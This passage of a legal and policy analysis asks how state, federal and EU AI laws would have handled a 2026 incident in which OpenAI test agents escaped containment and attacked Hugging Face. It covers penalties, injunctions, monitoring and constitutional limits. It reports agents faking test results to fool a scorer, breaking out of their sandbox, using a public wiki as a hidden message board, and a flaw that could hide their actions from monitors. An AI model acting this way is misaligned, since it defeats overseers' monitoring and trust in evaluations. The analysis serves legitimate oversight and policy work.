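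Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on July 20 OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. None of these measures stopped the whole company, and OpenAI said its August measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

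OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, a model not involved in the July attack. On August 7 it announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

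OpenAI made all these decisions itself, including those to resume. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the Astra delay. The July and September pauses came after a safeguard had failed. The Astra slowdown was closer to the halt required under an if-then commitment, because OpenAI acted when it saw signs of a dangerous ability rather than after Astra had caused harm.

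### What each law would have added

The next table shows how each text would have dealt with the July attack if it had applied to OpenAI since May. The entries are analysis, not rulings by a court or regulator.

| Law or proposal | Would it have required a halt before the attack? | Would it have informed a regulator? | Could someone have ordered a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Possibly | Probably, within 72 hours | Yes, a court |
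| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Probably not, because it exempted evaluation | Probably, within 72 hours | A court, if OpenAI had broken a duty |
| EU AI Act and Code | Under the Code, if OpenAI found the risk unacceptable; unclear under the Act | Possibly | The Commission, but its power over internal tests is unclear |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Only if OpenAI's framework promised one | Doubtful | Not under these laws |
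| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Possibly, through federal testing | Only over a refusal to take part in testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if the framework promised one | Probably | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No | Probably | A judge, but only if a catastrophe was near |
| Amodei's principles | Yes, if the standards covered containment and monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, if the pause covered this work | Not necessarily | The pause would already apply |

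SB 1047 is the hardest of these laws to judge. Its ban exempted the "reasonable evaluation" of a model, so OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied because its agents were taking a test. The Attorney General could have responded that a hacking test with weak containment is not reasonable, but would still have had to show an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the attack did minimal economic damage, but he worries that within six to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. A court might therefore have found the risk reasonable in July but unreasonable for the next model.

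SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI even to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether the attack would have to be reported under the California, New York or Illinois law.

One argument for reporting relies on the rule about models that deceive their developers. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts of agents taking a hacking test and found that the agents had successfully faked parts of about 7 percent of them, though only on a small scale. The test was not designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer rather than escape OpenAI's monitoring, and that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

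SB 53 is more likely to have required the Astra slowdown. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for "Critical" systems during development as well as before release. Continuing development without them would have been illegal if the framework OpenAI published to comply with SB 53 included that requirement.

OpenAI's September pause probably went further than any enacted state law required. An agent had reached an outside chatbot, but it caused no catastrophe and, as far as OpenAI reported, injured no one. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI paused because the incident contradicted its safety case, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. A law could likewise require a developer to stop when it discovers that a central assumption in its safety case is false.

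### Penalties and the cost of delay

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and spends $500 million on computing power for one training run. It takes in about $385 million a week, or $55 million a day. The table compares that revenue with the maximum penalties.

| Law or proposal | Maximum penalty for this developer | Share of one week's revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
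| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.3 percent | 26 minutes |
| Amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.3, then 0.8 percent | 26, then 79 minutes |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | 2.6, then 7.8 percent | 4, then 13 hours |
| SB 1047 | $50 million, then $150 million | 13, then 39 percent | 22 hours, then 2.7 days |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 156 percent | 11 days |

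The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day instead of a maximum. That comes to at least $7 million a week, or 1.8 percent of the developer's weekly revenue. Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles, as publicly described, give no figure to compare.

Delaying a new model by a week costs a developer less than a week's revenue, because customers keep paying for the old models. If the new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, or about $38 million a week, a four-week delay to finish the safeguards would cost about $154 million. Only the EU's maximum fine is clearly larger than that. If the developer thought it had a one in four chance of paying that maximum, the expected fine would be $150 million, about the same as the cost of the delay.

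Delaying a training run can also waste money on idle computers. If the $500 million run lasts 100 days, the computers cost about $5 million a day, so leaving them idle for two weeks would waste $70 million. A developer can usually use them for other work, as OpenAI did when it continued smaller training runs. Falling behind competitors may hurt the developer more. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

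Safeguards can also cost more than the fine for omitting them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. If $100 million of the hypothetical run's computing needed monitoring, the monitoring would cost about $20 million, which is 20 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. A company that cared only about money would skip the monitoring unless it expected a court to count many violations.

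Few companies consider only the fine, since a finding that a developer broke its safety promises could also drive away customers and help people who later sue. But these effects depend on publicity and are hard to predict. A legislature that wants fines alone to deter violations would need to link them to revenue, as the EU does, or to how long the violation lasts.

### Why an order can matter more than a fine

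An injunction could stop a developer that would treat a fine as a business expense, because disobeying an injunction is contempt of court and the judge can increase the penalties until the company stops. The order can also last until the safeguards are in place, so the company gains nothing by waiting.

Suppose the hypothetical developer earns 20 percent of its revenue in the EU, or about $77 million a week, and the Commission orders it to withdraw all its models there. After eight weeks the order would have cost the developer more than the maximum fine. An order covering only one new model would cost much less but would still remove the profit from releasing that model without safeguards.

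An order to withdraw products from the market works less well against danger inside the company. The model at the center of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI (2026). Withdrawing OpenAI's products from the EU would have put pressure on the company but would not have directly stopped that model. To prevent this kind of incident, an authority needs a clear power to stop a test or training run.

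### Detecting danger before release

A regulator cannot order a halt over a danger that the developer has not recognized. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on the evaluations that led to the attack. It reports that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, but even a less effective monitor might have helped.

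People also need to act on the warning signs they see. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. About eight weeks passed between the observations in late May and the alert in July. If a law had required OpenAI to report unauthorized internet access within 72 hours of an employee noticing it, a regulator could have asked questions in early June. Under SB 53, the company could have concluded that it had nothing to report.

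After the attack, OpenAI proposed closing part of this gap. It asked that SB 53 require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That fits the July attack, but the proposal might miss a model that sabotaged its developer's own research. In November, California published recommendations for legislation on safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

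Companies can also delay disclosing what they find. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about its agents using a public wiki as a message board. According to CTech, OpenAI responded that the industry lacked "a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behavior during training, evaluation and deployment. That is a fair description and a good reason for lawmakers to write such a standard.

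A regulator could depend less on the company's own reports if outsiders worked inside the company. Amodei proposes evaluators who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such an evaluator might have heard about the agents' internet access in May, but would have needed the right to tell a regulator without OpenAI's permission.

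Wijk and colleagues had much less power in their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company chose the dates they would examine. Earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remedies were outside their scope, and OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Their report explains the attack well, but it was not designed to determine whether OpenAI should have stopped earlier or when it was safe to resume.

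Monitoring systems have weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research said an earlier pilot review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A law that requires monitoring should therefore also require someone to test the monitoring system by attacking it.

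### The speed of courts and agencies

The main attack on Hugging Face lasted a few days. Even a developer required to report within 72 hours of discovery could have met the deadline after the attack had ended, and California usually allows 15 days. The European Commission was still asking OpenAI questions in November, and California's attorney general sued four months after the attack.

Courts can move faster, because a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, before a full hearing, if the government shows an urgent need. But the government first has to know what happened, and a judge will probably want more evidence than an alarming log file before stopping a $500 million training run. According to The Decoder, METR says a full independent investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

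The executive branch can act without waiting for a court. The White House did so in June when it restricted the release of Anthropic's models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But limits on release could not have prevented the July attack, because it came from an internal test.

Even the developer may be too slow to stop a dangerous activity. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the September incident, the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If this was one of the most serious alerts, OpenAI took about five times as long as its procedure allowed.

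No agency could reliably intervene within those two and a half hours, but the law can require the developer to have an automatic shutdown, test it regularly and pause when a monitor fails. Officials would then check the shutdown before an emergency and punish a company that had disabled it. They would also need the power to order longer halts, because a developer may be tempted to restart too early.

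### Developers beyond a regulator's reach

The EU AI Act can cover a foreign developer that supplies a model in the EU. But the developer could avoid an order restricting the model's supply there by leaving the EU market and continuing to train elsewhere. Its departure would also do little to protect Europeans from an AI agent that attacked their computers from abroad.

California is in a stronger position because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Its courts can enforce orders against companies with offices, staff and bank accounts in the state, even if their computers are in Texas. They would have much more trouble enforcing an order against a developer with no assets in the United States. New York's law applies only to models that a company develops or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer could escape the law by keeping a model out of the state,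 though few would want to give up such a large market.

States with no frontier AI law can use more general laws. Alabama's attorney general began investigating whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection laws by failing to ensure its products were safe, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Such laws may help punish deception or compensate victims, but they were not written to govern when a company may train a model.

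A federal law could cover every data center in the United States, whichever state the developer chose. It could not directly stop a training run in China or the United Arab Emirates. Export controls on chips might slow such a run, but stopping it would probably require an agreement between governments.

### Constitutional objections to state laws

State laws also face objections under the US Constitution apart from federal preemption. For example, a company could argue that requiring it to publish a framework and summaries of its risk assessments violates the First Amendment by forcing it to express opinions about a disputed danger.

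Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California support this argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content and prepare reports on that risk for the state. The second decision poses a particular difficulty for SB 53 because it suggests that a state cannot avoid the objection merely by keeping the reports confidential.

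The states can credibly reply that the Supreme Court allows governments to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell, and that many safety laws depend on such disclosures. Whether testers defeated a filter is a fact about a product. The two California laws concerned companies' judgments about lawful but objectionable speech, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A court might still distinguish reporting a test result from predicting a catastrophe, which requires more opinion.

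The compelled-speech objection threatens the framework laws more than a direct ban like the one in SB 1047. A rule against releasing a dangerous model regulates conduct and does not require the developer to publish its views, though a company that wanted to publish model weights might argue that the ban restricted its speech. If a court struck down SB 53's duty to publish a framework, the state might have no framework left to enforce, even though both SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain clauses meant to preserve the rest of the law.

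The other main objection concerns interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively. A developer could argue that California is setting rules for training in Texas and for customers in Ohio, especially since companies rarely build a separate model for each state.

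The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, and its similarity to the New York and Illinois laws makes it easier to comply with all three. But the pork law regulated sales within California, so a developer that trained its model elsewhere and sold nothing in the state would have a stronger case against SB 53.

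New York's territorial limit makes its law more likely to survive such a challenge, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. California could add a similar limit and still regulate the companies based there. A future state law that stopped training everywhere would be harder to defend than one that restricted training or release within the state.

The December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to sue states and called for funding restrictions tied to their enforcement of certain AI laws. Even a weak lawsuit could delay a halt if a judge suspended the law while considering the case. A legislature can reduce that risk by writing the duty to install safeguards separately from the duty to publish, so that the safeguard duty survives if a court strikes down the publication duty.
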